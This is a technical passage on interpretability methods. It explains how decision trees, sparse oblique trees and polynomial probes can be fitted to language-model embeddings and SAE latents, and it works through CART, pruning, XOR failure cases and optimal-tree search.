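Latents can also fail to activate on inputs that fit their concept. In feature absorption, this happens because a more specific latent suppresses a general one. For example, a latent for dates might be inactive on "Tuesday" because a separate latent for weekdays is active instead. A tree can test for dates first and then, if that latent is inactive, for weekdays. Each such exception requires another split, but the split is visible in the tree's written rules. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE reduces absorption by arranging the latents in a hierarchy, but it is not a decision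 tree.

A latent that predicts the label may be tracking something trivial. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They found many, but a large number also depended on the prompt's format, the order of the answers or the letter of the correct option. Of the latents used by a competing method they adapted, 95.5% failed their test for such artefacts. However, a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, so about 59% would fail if the measures were independent. The result still suggests that anyone who finds a useful split on a latent should reorder the answers and reword the prompt before trusting the latent's label.

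#### Do latents make better probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents make better inputs than raw embeddings on 113 yes/no datasets. They worked mainly with the last token's embedding from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and used them to fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared this with logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, all fitted to the raw embedding.

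For their main comparisons, they used validation data to choose a method for each dataset, because choosing by test scores would have favoured whichever side had more candidates. They did this once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the test AUCs. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The SAE probes gave no average gain when examples were scarce or the classes unbalanced, and none over plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

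The probes with 128 latents were more accurate than those with 16, which suggests that a tree limited to three or four would lose accuracy. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the three datasets they examined, the top-ranked latent alone did better on the shifted test texts than all eight together. The AUC rose by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. In those cases, a tree with a single split could be both readable and fairly robust.

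The study did not fit trees to the latents, so it does not show whether a tree could use them better than logistic regression does. Its method of choosing latents, which compares their averages between classes, could also discard latents that a tree needs. Suppose that two latents are each active half the time, independently, and that the label is positive when exactly one of them is active. Each latent then has the same average in both classes, so the filter would discard both. A tree given both latents could predict the label perfectly, although a linear probe could not.

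#### When the latents themselves are wrong

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the weak point is how an SAE computes its latents. Like Garg and colleagues, they hold that a linear readout may fail to recover concepts that a model has stored linearly, and that recovering them then requires a non-linear method.

Projecting onto a feature's direction can mislead a tree when the feature directions are not orthogonal. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and feature 1 is measured by projecting the vector onto its direction. The reading is 1 if feature 1 is active alone at full strength, −0.5 if feature 2 or 3 is, and 0 if nothing is active. A tree trained on these cases will put its threshold halfway between 0 and 1 and predict that feature 1 is present when the reading is above 0.5. If features 1 and 2 are then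 active together at full strength, which never happened in training, the reading is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the tree misses feature 1.

The vector does contain the answer. If strengths can't be negative, the only way to produce this vector with two features or fewer is to have 1 and 2 both active at full strength. Classical sparse coding finds such solutions by solving a small optimisation problem for every vector:

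minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The columns of D are the feature directions, and z holds their strengths. An SAE replaces this search with a fixed encoder that treats every vector the same way, which is much faster but less accurate. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the encoder was the largest source of error, that more training data didn't fix it, and that it made SAEs fail on new combinations of concepts. Sparse coding was almost as accurate on new combinations as on familiar ones. Running the search separately for each vector also helped considerably when D came from an SAE.

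Anyone fitting a tree to latents can keep the SAE's dictionary, and any descriptions people have written for it, and recompute the latents' strengths by sparse coding. This takes more computing time per token and won't help with latents that were already meaningless. It makes most sense when the tree has to work on combinations that are rare in the training data.

### Scores for named concepts

The remaining option is to choose the concepts first. For each one, such as "French", "question" or "computer code", a researcher collects examples with and without it and trains a linear probe. The probe's score, wⱼ·h + bⱼ, becomes one coordinate. A tree trained on these scores might first test for code and then for French, so a reader can follow its rules without looking up what each coordinate represents.

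Splitting on probe scores also solves the rotation problem, because each score is a weighted sum of all the dimensions. Rotating the embedding and retraining the L2 probes changes none of the scores, so the tree stays the same. The tree can also beat a linear probe trained on the label itself. For example, three splits are enough to determine the colour of an Othello stone if linear probes can decode both of the facts that determine it.

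The main drawback is the need for examples. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, criticise TCAV for this. TCAV is a well-known earlier method that finds directions for concepts from sets of examples. A researcher also has to think of the right concepts, because a tree can't split on one that nobody listed. As a compromise, Le Bail and colleagues propose training an SAE together with a classifier so that the latents relevant to a task gather in a small group. The user doesn't have to define any concepts and gets a short list of latents to inspect. Their classifier learns to reproduce the language model's own decisions, so the method is better suited to explaining those decisions than to finding out what else an embedding contains.

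Errors in the concept probes add up along a path. If each probe is right 95% of the time and a path uses three of them, all three could be right as little as 85% of the time. The probes' mistakes may also be correlated with the label, and the tree can then use them to predict it. For example, a score for "formal" might be especially high on legal documents, and a tree for detecting legal text could split at a threshold far above the point where ordinary formal writing begins. The split would still be named "formal", although it would be detecting something else. Converting each score to yes or no at the probe's own threshold before fitting the tree prevents this problem, but usually makes the tree less accurate.

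### Comparing like with like

If a tree on SAE latents beats a linear probe on raw dimensions, the improvement may come from the latents rather than the tree. Fitting a linear probe to the latents too tests this. There are then four scores to report, one for each classifier on each set of coordinates, and only the difference between the tree and the linear probe on the same coordinates shows what the tree added. This check is essential for concept scores, because the concept probes were trained on labelled examples, which give the tree information that a linear probe on the raw embedding lacks.

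Splitting on neurons needs extra care because they belong to one feed-forward block, while the embedding also contains everything that earlier layers and the attention blocks have added. If an early layer has identified a text's language, a later layer's neurons may carry little information about it even though the later embedding still contains it. A tree's failure on those neurons is therefore not evidence that the embedding lacks the property. The comparison with boosted trees on neuron projections, discussed below, also depends on what input the linear probe received.

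Trying all five kinds of coordinates and reporting the best test score would also overstate the tree's performance. It is safer to choose the coordinates on validation texts and use the test texts only once, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their main comparisons. Anything else learned from data, including the principal components, the choice of latents and the concept probes, should come from the training texts alone.

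## Fitting a decision tree to embeddings

After choosing the coordinates, a researcher needs an algorithm to choose the splits. The usual one is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It chooses one split at a time without revising earlier ones. This makes it fast enough for hundreds of coordinates, but it can miss a very good tree whose first split is useless by itself, and it often picks splits that fit only noise.

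### How CART chooses a split

CART starts with all the training examples in one group and then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the examples by one coordinate. The midpoint between each pair of neighbouring distinct values is a candidate threshold, so the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give the thresholds 0.35 and 0.7.
2. Measure how mixed the labels would be on the two sides of each threshold.
3. Do the same for every other coordinate, and keep the split that leaves the labels least mixed.
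4. Treat each side as a new group and start again, until a stopping rule applies.
5. Give each leaf the most common label among its training examples, or the proportion of positives if the tree has to output scores.

The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. For a group in which a proportion p of the examples are positive, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two random draws from the group (with replacement) have different labels. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The impurity after a split is the average over the two sides, weighted by their sizes:

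G(split) = (n₁/n)·G₁ + (n₂/n)·G₂

Once the examples are sorted by their value on a coordinate, CART can score every threshold on that coordinate in one pass, moving one example at a time from one side of the split to the other and updating the counts. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the running time of such a greedy algorithm grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

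### A worked example

Suppose a coordinate's values are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and an example is positive when its value lies between −1 and 1. A third of the examples are positive, so the impurity starts at 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)² = 0.444.

| Threshold | Positives below it | Positives above it | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| −1 | 0% | 50% | 0.333 |
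| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.444 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.333 |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0.400 |

The thresholds −1 and 1 tie for the lowest impurity, and in a real sample small random differences would break the tie. If CART picks −1, everything below it is negative and becomes a leaf. The examples above −1 are half positive, and a second split at 1 separates them perfectly. The impurity is now zero, and the tree has three leaves:

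- Is the coordinate above −1? If not, the answer is "negative".
- If it is, is the coordinate above 1? If so, the answer is "negative"; otherwise it is "positive".

No single threshold on this coordinate classifies more than two thirds of the examples correctly, which is no better than always answering "negative". A linear probe on this coordinate has the same limit, and its AUC is 0.5 because a random positive example has a higher value than a random negative one exactly half the time.

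The example also shows why CART chooses splits by Gini impurity rather than by counting errors. Before the first split, the best guess is "negative", which is wrong for a third of the examples. After the split at −1, the best guesses are still wrong for a third of them, so the error count doesn't improve. Gini impurity falls because one side is now pure. In tests on 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees were significantly more accurate with Gini impurity and similar measures than with error counts.

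### Stopping and pruning

Without a stopping rule, CART usually keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, so a training accuracy of 100% means very little. Common rules limit the depth, set a minimum number of examples per leaf, or require a minimum drop in impurity. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) multiplies the impurity drop by the fraction of all examples that are in the group being split, so a split affecting few examples needs a larger drop.

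Requiring each split to lower the impurity by a minimum amount can stop a tree too early. In the worked example, the first split lowers the impurity by 0.111. The second lowers it by 0.5 in a group with two thirds of the examples, which is 0.333 when weighted by the group's share of the examples. With a minimum of 0.2, the tree would stop before the first split and never reach the second, which lowers the impurity three times as much.

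Pruning avoids this by growing a large tree first and cutting it back afterwards. Cost-complexity pruning keeps the subtree with the lowest value of

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

In the worked example, the penalized error is 1/3 + λ for a single leaf and 3λ for the three-leaf tree, so pruning keeps both splits as long as λ is below 1/6. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training texts into, say, five parts, fit the tree on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set.

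Deep trees have other problems. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of trees and neural networks, note that the lower nodes of a tree receive few training examples and tend to overfit, and that an example sent down the wrong branch can't return to the right one. If a split's threshold is 0.4, a token with a value of 0.39 goes down the branch for smaller values, however strongly its other coordinates favor the other branch. In a linear probe, a difference of 0.01 in that value would barely change the score.

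### When no first split helps

In the earlier example, two independent SAE latents, A and B, are each active half the time, and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), positive when exactly one is active. The impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on either latent leaves half the examples on each side positive, so the impurity stays at 0.5. But a tree that splits on A and then splits both sides on B has four pure leaves.

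If A and B were the only coordinates, CART would find this tree as long as it could make splits that gain nothing. But with 768 coordinates, the other 766 are just as good as A and B for the first split, and chance patterns in the sample decide which one wins. Tan and colleagues proved how serious this is when all the coordinates are balanced, independent and binary. With n training examples and d coordinates, the chance that a given example's path through the tree ever includes a split on A or B is at most

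2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1)

For 10,000 examples and 768 coordinates, the limit is about 4%. A deeper tree doesn't help, because each split roughly halves the remaining examples and they soon run out. The training set would need about 2¹⁹⁰ examples for the limit to reach 50%.

Greedy trees can learn some interactions. Tan and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each coordinate is +1 or −1. CART can split on x₁ and x₂ first because each affects the average output, and x₃ then becomes useful. If x₁ has only a weak effect of its own, αx₁, the number of examples CART needs grows at least in proportion to 1/α², up to an exponential limit.

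The failure on XOR also depends on the coordinates being balanced. If A and B are each independently active on only 10% of the examples, then 90% of the examples are positive when A is active, and only 10% are when it is inactive. A split on A lowers the impurity from 0.295 to 0.180, and CART can then split on B. XOR is therefore a bigger risk when coordinates fall on either side of the threshold about equally often, as principal components tend to. A later section discusses whether language models contain balanced XOR features.

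### Searching whole trees

One remedy is a lookahead tree, which judges a split by the splits that could follow it (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). One step of lookahead is enough for XOR, because splitting on A and then splitting both branches on B brings the impurity to zero. However, the algorithm has to try combinations of splits, and 768 yes/no coordinates already form 294,528 pairs. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) mentions cases where an older version of lookahead produced much worse trees than the ordinary greedy method.

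Optimal-tree methods compare whole trees. The best known is GOSDT, introduced by Lin, Zhong and colleagues in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020). In its basic form, it minimises the error plus λ times the number of leaves, as cost-complexity pruning does, but over all possible trees instead of the subtrees of one greedy tree.

GOSDT saves time by ruling out many trees at once. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has four leaves and misclassifies 10% of the examples, for a total of 0.14. If the finished leaves of a partly built tree misclassify 12%, and completing the tree would give it at least three leaves, its total can't be lower than 0.15. GOSDT can discard that partial tree and every tree that extends it. When the search ends, the result is provably the best tree on the training data. If the user stops it early, GOSDT reports how far from the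 best its current tree could be.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on Monk 2, a classic test dataset, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with 9. Optimal trees, such as those GOSDT produces, are usually only modestly more accurate. In tests by van der Linden and colleagues, they beat CART on new data by an average of 1.3 percentage points at a maximum depth of three, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. The main benefit for a reader is the smaller tree, since CART with no depth limit was about as accurate as the optimal trees of depth five but produced trees five times as large.

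#### Too many coordinates

Searching for the optimal tree becomes very slow with hundreds of continuous coordinates. GOSDT requires yes/no inputs, so each threshold on a continuous coordinate becomes a separate input. Lin and colleagues say it can handle "a few continuous features". *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) introduces ConTree, which works directly on continuous values. On each of 16 test datasets, which had between 3 and 27 coordinates, ConTree found the best tree of depth three in under three minutes, but on four of them it failed to finish a search at depth four within four hours.

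Van der Linden and colleagues put the practical limit for trees of depth four at about 250 yes/no inputs when there are 100,000 examples. An embedding with 768 coordinates and ten thresholds on each has 7,680 inputs, about thirty times that limit. Preselecting twenty-five coordinates, with ten thresholds each, would bring the number down to 250. Using so few thresholds seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, since Brita and colleagues gained an average of just 0.7% by searching all possible thresholds.

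Babbar and colleagues offer a compromise called SPLIT, which searches thoroughly near the root, where a bad choice does the most damage, and initially fills in the lower levels greedily. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. They prove that on some data a greedy tree stays close to 50% accuracy while SPLIT is nearly perfect. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, evaluates each first split by completing the rest of the tree greedily. This works for XOR of two coordinates but not of three, because the first split would still leave an XOR of two for the greedy step. LicketySPLIT's running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, so it would take about 900 times as long with 7,680 inputs as with 250.

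### Splits that fit noise

With 10,000 examples and 768 continuous coordinates, CART has about 7.7 million candidates (9,999 × 768) for its first split. Many are nearly the same, because splits at neighbouring thresholds on one coordinate differ in where they place a single example. But even with only one threshold per coordinate, some useless splits will do well by chance.

If we have 200 examples, half of them positive, with 768 coordinates of pure noise, we can split each coordinate at its median and label the two sides in whichever way fits better. With labels fixed in advance, the accuracy of one split would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√200, or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 768 independent deviations is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, so the best split scores about 62% on its training data but would score 50% on new data.

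| Noise coordinates tried | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 20 | 58% | 53% | 51% |
| 768 | 62% | 55% | 52% |

These are typical training accuracies for the best median split. CART also tries every other threshold, so it can score even higher on noise. The problem gets worse deeper in the tree, where fewer examples remain. The best of 768 noise splits typically scores about 66% in a balanced group of 100 examples and about 72% in a balanced group of 50.

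Van der Linden and colleagues saw a similar effect on data they generated from small trees. As the number of coordinates rose from two to eight, CART added more splits that were not in the original tree, and its accuracy fell. Optimal trees kept their accuracy. They overfit small datasets without size tuning, but with it they were more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth.

By the same arithmetic, a search for XOR is possible. Among the 294,528 pairs of noise coordinates, the best XOR rule would typically reach only about 52% accuracy on 10,000 examples, so a real XOR feature would stand out. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that, for a function of a fixed number of coordinates, an exhaustive search needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d, so the obstacle is computing time.

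### Settings for a small tree

**Depth and number of leaves.** One to four is a sensible range of depths to compare by cross-validation. Limiting the number of leaves is often better than limiting depth, because a tree may need three tests on one side and only one on the other. Van der Linden and colleagues compared five ways of tuning optimal trees, including depth, number of splits and minimum leaf size, and found that all five gave similar accuracy. Tuning depth was the fastest but produced slightly larger trees.

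**Minimum leaf size.** A leaf with 20 training examples, all positive, is weaker evidence than it appears. If 14% of all examples reaching that leaf were negative, a sample of 20 would still contain no negatives about 5% of the time. For a leaf with 100 examples, a negative rate of 3% gives the same 5% chance. Both rates are too optimistic because CART picked the leaf for its purity. Tokens from a single long review could also fill a leaf, and standard software counts only rows, so the number of separate texts must be checked separately.

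**Class imbalance.** If 1% of the examples are positive, a leaf where 30% are positive is useful, but majority vote still labels it "negative". One solution is to use the proportion of positives in each leaf as a score and report AUC. Another is to give each positive example a weight of 99, so that both classes have equal total weight. A leaf with 30 positives and 70 negatives then counts as 98% positive, which is no longer a realistic probability. Lin and colleagues also let GOSDT optimise AUC or balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) directly. For a fair comparison, the linear probe should be trained with the same example weights.

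Preselecting coordinates reduces accidental splits and makes optimal search feasible, but the selection must use only the training part of each cross-validation round. If someone picks the best of the 768 noise coordinates using all 200 examples, then cross-validates a tree with one split on it, the tree will still score about 62% on the held-out examples, because the selection already used them.

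In *PEACH*, Cao, Han and Chung (2024) reduced 768 dimensions by grouping similar ones and averaging each group before fitting trees. On the three datasets where they varied the number of inputs, accuracy changed little beyond about 20 inputs. However, they had first fine-tuned the language models on the same labels, which probably concentrates the relevant information in fewer directions than in an ordinary embedding. They also allowed trees up to 95 levels deep, so their result may not apply to trees small enough for a person to read.

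As with SAE latents, testing coordinates one at a time would discard both coordinates in a balanced XOR. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a boosted model, which in one experiment consisted of 40 one-split trees. Such a model would keep at most 40 of the 7.7 million thresholds, but it has a similar weakness because a sum of one-split trees can't represent XOR. Anyone who suspects an interaction should also test pairs of coordinates.

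### Do the same splits return?

A tree can be accurate even though its particular splits are largely accidental. If two coordinates are nearly identical, a few training examples may determine which one CART uses at the root. Every later split depends on that choice, so the rest of the tree may change too.

On six tabular datasets, Babbar and colleagues found between 27 and 850 different trees, with a maximum depth of five, whose combined penalty for errors and leaves was within 0.01 of the minimum. Embeddings usually have many more coordinates than these tables have columns, and many coordinates carry overlapping information, so even more trees could come this close to the best one. One tree is therefore not enough to support a claim such as "the model stores this property in neuron 2760."

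A simple way to check whether a tree's splits are stable is to resample the training texts with replacement and refit the tree about 100 times, recording the neuron and threshold at each of the top splits. If the same neuron is at the root 95 times with a similar threshold, that split is stable. If the root varies among a dozen neurons, the next step is to compare the trees' predictions. If the predictions agree, the neurons probably carry the same information, and it is more accurate to name the whole group than any single neuron. If the predictions also differ, the tree is too unstable to interpret.

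A split that recurs across bootstrap resamples may still be an accident of the data, because each resample contains about 63% of the original texts and can reproduce their accidental patterns. Fitting a separate tree to each half of the data is a stricter test because the halves share no texts, but each tree then has fewer examples.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

If small changes in the data produce different trees, averaging many trees should cancel some of their errors. A random forest does this by fitting each tree to a different resample of the data and allowing each split to use only a random subset of the coordinates. The forest's score is the average of the trees' scores. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have a correlation of ρ, the average of M trees has variance

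σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.3 and 100 trees, the variance is about 0.31σ². More trees would hardly reduce it further, because averaging can't remove the variance due to correlation between trees. The forest restricts each split to a random subset of coordinates to reduce this correlation.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. For a yes/no label, the model keeps a running score F for each example and converts it to a probability p = sigmoid(F). The next tree learns to predict y − p, where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. A positive example with p = 0.3 has an error of 0.7, so the new tree should raise its score, while a negative example with the same p has an error of −0.3. The model then adds a fraction η of the new tree's output, often about a tenth:

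F(new) = F(old) + η × (output of the new tree)

Both methods lose the single path that makes one tree readable. At most three tests fully explain an answer from a tree of depth three, but up to 300 contribute to each answer from an ensemble of 100 such trees, and the path through any one tree accounts for only a small part of it. Changing one coordinate may switch branches in dozens of trees. Li and colleagues say the performance gain comes "at the expense of interpretability".

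A small tree can be trained to imitate an ensemble, which recovers some readability. Li and colleagues describe an early method of this kind, TREPAN, in which a neural network labels extra examples so that the lower nodes of the tree don't run short of data. A forest could likewise label embeddings of unlabelled text, which are easy to produce. The small tree explains the forest only as far as the two agree. If they agree on 90% of new examples, the tree's rules misdescribe the forest's answer on the other 10%.

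An ensemble is also a useful first test of whether a small tree is worth fitting. If boosted trees can't beat a linear probe on the same coordinates, a single small tree probably won't either. Balanced XOR is an exception. Tan and colleagues prove that random forests fail on it for the same reason as CART, but an optimal tree with only four leaves could succeed.

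## Oblique trees, polynomials and other interpretable classifiers

An axis-aligned tree needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary, and a linear probe has only one linear boundary, so it can't represent XOR. Several other classifiers avoid both problems and still have fairly short formulas. Some are trees that test a weighted sum at each split, and others add products or curves to a linear probe.

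### Sparse oblique trees

An oblique split compares a weighted sum with a threshold:

if w·x + b ≥ 0, go right; otherwise, go left

Each split in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates with a threshold. A linear probe uses the same decision rule, so an oblique tree with one split is a linear probe. A larger tree is a sequence of probes, each applied only to the examples that earlier ones send to it. In a sparse oblique tree most of the weights are zero, so each split uses only some of the coordinates.

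For the XOR of two SAE latents A and B, each equal to 0 or 1, three leaves are enough:

- Is A + B above 0.5? If not, the answer is "negative".
- If it is, is A + B above 1.5? If so, the answer is "negative"; otherwise it is "positive".

The weights are hard to find. The oblique version of CART adjusts one weight at a time to reduce impurity. As Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali explain in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, impurity jumps whenever an example crosses the boundary, so there is no gradient to follow and the search tends to get stuck. The resulting trees often do worse on new data than axis-aligned trees of similar size.

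#### Tree Alternating Optimization

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's own algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), improves a whole tree at once instead of growing it split by split. It starts with a tree of fixed shape, either one from CART or a complete tree with random weights, and tries to minimise

(number of training errors) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights at split i. The steps are:

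1. Start at the bottom of the tree and work upwards one level at a time. Two nodes at the same depth never receive the same example, so TAO can optimise them separately while it holds the rest of the tree fixed.
2. At a leaf, choose the most common label among the examples that reach it.
3. At a split, try each example on both branches. If only the left branch gives the right answer, mark the example "left", and if only the right branch does, mark it "right". If both branches are right or both are wrong, ignore the example, because this split can't change the outcome.
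4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict "left" or "right" from the coordinates. Its weights become the new split.
5. Repeat from the bottom until the total hardly falls. Then delete branches that no example reaches, and turn any subtree whose examples all share a label into a leaf.

XOR shows why step 3 matters. An ordinary logistic regression on the labels learns nothing at the root, because the two classes have the same average. Suppose, though, that the root's left branch is already a "negative" leaf and its right branch already asks whether A + B is above 1.5. TAO then marks the examples like this:

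| A and B | Left branch | Right branch | Mark at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither active | Right answer | Wrong answer | Left |
| Exactly one active | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right |
| Both active | Right answer | Right answer | Ignored |

Without the last row, a linear rule can separate "left" from "right", and logistic regression finds A + B > 0.5.

This worked because the lower split was already correct. With a random start and hundreds of irrelevant coordinates, TAO may well miss a balanced XOR, as CART does. It stops when no change to a single level improves the tree, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali give no guarantee of how close the result is to the best tree. Running TAO from several random starts and keeping the tree with the lowest total is a sensible precaution.

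The L1 penalty removes whole splits as well as single weights. If it drives all the weights at a split to zero, the split sends every example the same way and TAO can delete it. Raising λ therefore gives a smaller tree with fewer coordinates per split.

Using the same penalty at every split also tends to leave the root with more weights than the splits below it, because the root's errors are summed over all the training examples. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán correct this in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* by multiplying the penalty at each split by nᵢ^α, where nᵢ is the number of examples that reach it. With α = 0, as in ordinary TAO, the penalty per example at a root with 60,000 examples is a tenth of that at a split with 6,000, while α = 1 makes the two equal. A short rule at the root is especially useful to a reader because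 every example passes through it.

#### Results on image networks

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, used TAO to train trees that replaced the final layers of VGG16, an image classifier they had fine-tuned on 16 classes such as goldfish and school bus. The trees predicted the class from the 8,192 neurons of the last convolutional layer.

| Classifier on the same neurons | Test error | Nodes, including leaves | Neurons used |
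|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own final layers | 6.79% | – | 8,192 |
| Sparse oblique tree | 7.90% | 39 | 1,366 |
| Sparse oblique tree, larger λ | 9.56% | 31 | 408 |
| CART | 21.2% | 1,381 | 619 |

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán did the same with LeNet-5, a much smaller network, on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Their best oblique tree had 12 leaves and a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the network. CART's tree had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%, while an axis-aligned tree fitted with TAO had 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%. Better fitting alone therefore reduced the error by less than two points, and most of the improvement came from the oblique splits.

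These trees are small, but their splits are hard to put into words because they combine weights on many unnamed neurons. The 39-node tree has 19 splits and uses 1,366 different neurons, an average of at least 72 per split. The 31-node tree averages at least 27 per split. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, individual splits have between 32 and 219 non-zero weights on 400 neurons.

The researchers learned more from the shape of the trees and from the images. Hada and colleagues' 31-node tree placed container ships near killer whales and coral reefs. Goldfish, which the training pictures show in bowls, were on a branch far from the other sea animals. This suggests that the network relies partly on backgrounds. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán traced each split's weights back to regions of the picture. In one split between shoes and bags, the weights were concentrated on a spot where a bag has a corner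 and a shoe has a gap. When they drew the missing corner onto a bag that the network had mistaken for a shoe, the network classified it correctly. Weights on a late transformer layer can't be traced back to particular words in this way, because one token's embedding can carry information from any earlier token.

Hada and colleagues also checked whether the network uses the neurons in the splits. They set to zero the neurons that would send an image down an unwanted branch, then ran the original final layers on the remaining activations. In most cases the network's output changed as the tree predicted, with about 200 of the 8,192 neurons critical to each change. But the labels were the classes the network was trained to output, and a property that a researcher chooses, such as whether a text is formal, may be spread across far more neurons.

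Sparse oblique trees also have the rotation problem. After Hada and colleagues rotated the neuron axes, an oblique tree with no sparsity penalty did as well as before, but a sparse one had an error of 11.3%.

Hada and colleagues describe no control experiment with a linear probe on the same neurons, so it isn't clear how much the branches contributed. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali make this comparison on raw pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, linear classifiers have an error of about 12%, against 5.69% for a sparse oblique tree with 37 splits. The tree's advantage is probably smaller on a late layer, because classes tend to be easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

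#### Use on transformers

Hada and colleagues suggest that their method would work on language, but they tested it only on images. In *Softmax Tree* (2021), Zharmagambetov, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán, from the same group, later built a tree for language tasks with thousands of classes, but their aim was speed. A tutorial for YDF, a decision-forest library, classifies text with a forest fitted to principal components of GPT-2's first hidden layer. Neither uses a single small sparse oblique tree to examine a language model's layers, and published examples of that are hard to find.

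Anyone who tries an oblique tree should compare it with a linear probe that has the same number of non-zero weights. For example, a tree with three splits of ten neurons each should be compared with a probe on thirty neurons. If the scores are equal, the branches add nothing. The tree is most likely to beat the probe when different groups of examples need different linear rules. Suppose the task is to detect whether a text contains an error, and the model represents errors in code and in prose along unrelated directions. The root could separate code from prose, and each branch could then use its own short linear rule.

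The inputs can come from several layers. In *A Simple, Effective Way to Improve Neural Net Classification*, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán joined the activations of several layers into one vector and trained a sparse oblique tree on it. On a transformer, this would show whether a property depends on combining layers, but the tree would have many more coordinates to search.

### Neural-backed decision trees

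An earlier attempt to combine trees and networks took the splits from the network's own weights. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, began with the final layer of an image classifier, which has one weight vector per class. They repeatedly joined the most similar classes into groups, which produced a tree, and gave each node the average weight vector of the classes below it. At a node with two branches, an embedding h goes left with probability

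sigmoid((n_left − n_right)·h)

where n_left and n_right are the two branches' vectors. This again is a linear probe. The classifier multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the leaf with the highest product, so a doubtful decision near the root need not ruin the answer.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the tree reached 77.1% accuracy, slightly above the original network's 75.9%. An ordinary tree on the same network's features reached 64.5%. OC1, an older greedy method for oblique trees, reached only 38.7%, which shows that oblique splits can do badly without a good fitting algorithm.

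Wan and colleagues got these results by training the network further with an extra loss that rewarded good decisions in the tree. A probe has to leave the network unchanged, so the accuracy is weak evidence about probing. The grouping step still works on a frozen model. For example, someone who has trained a linear probe to tell fifty languages apart could cluster its weight vectors to see which languages it treats as similar.

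### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A linear probe can also gain power from products of coordinates:

s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …, with p = sigmoid(s)

The sums run over all coordinates, then all pairs, then all triples. For a single coordinate, s = 1 − z² is positive only when z lies between −1 and 1, a condition that no single threshold on z can represent. For two latents equal to 0 or 1, s = A + B − 2AB − 0.5 is positive only when exactly one of them is 1, so a second-degree polynomial can represent XOR.

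Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, used such polynomials to detect harmful prompts. One of their models, Gemma 3 27B, has 5,376 residual dimensions and therefore about 14 million pairs, so they didn't fit a separate weight for each. Instead, they wrote the term of degree k as

Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ, with r from 1 to 64

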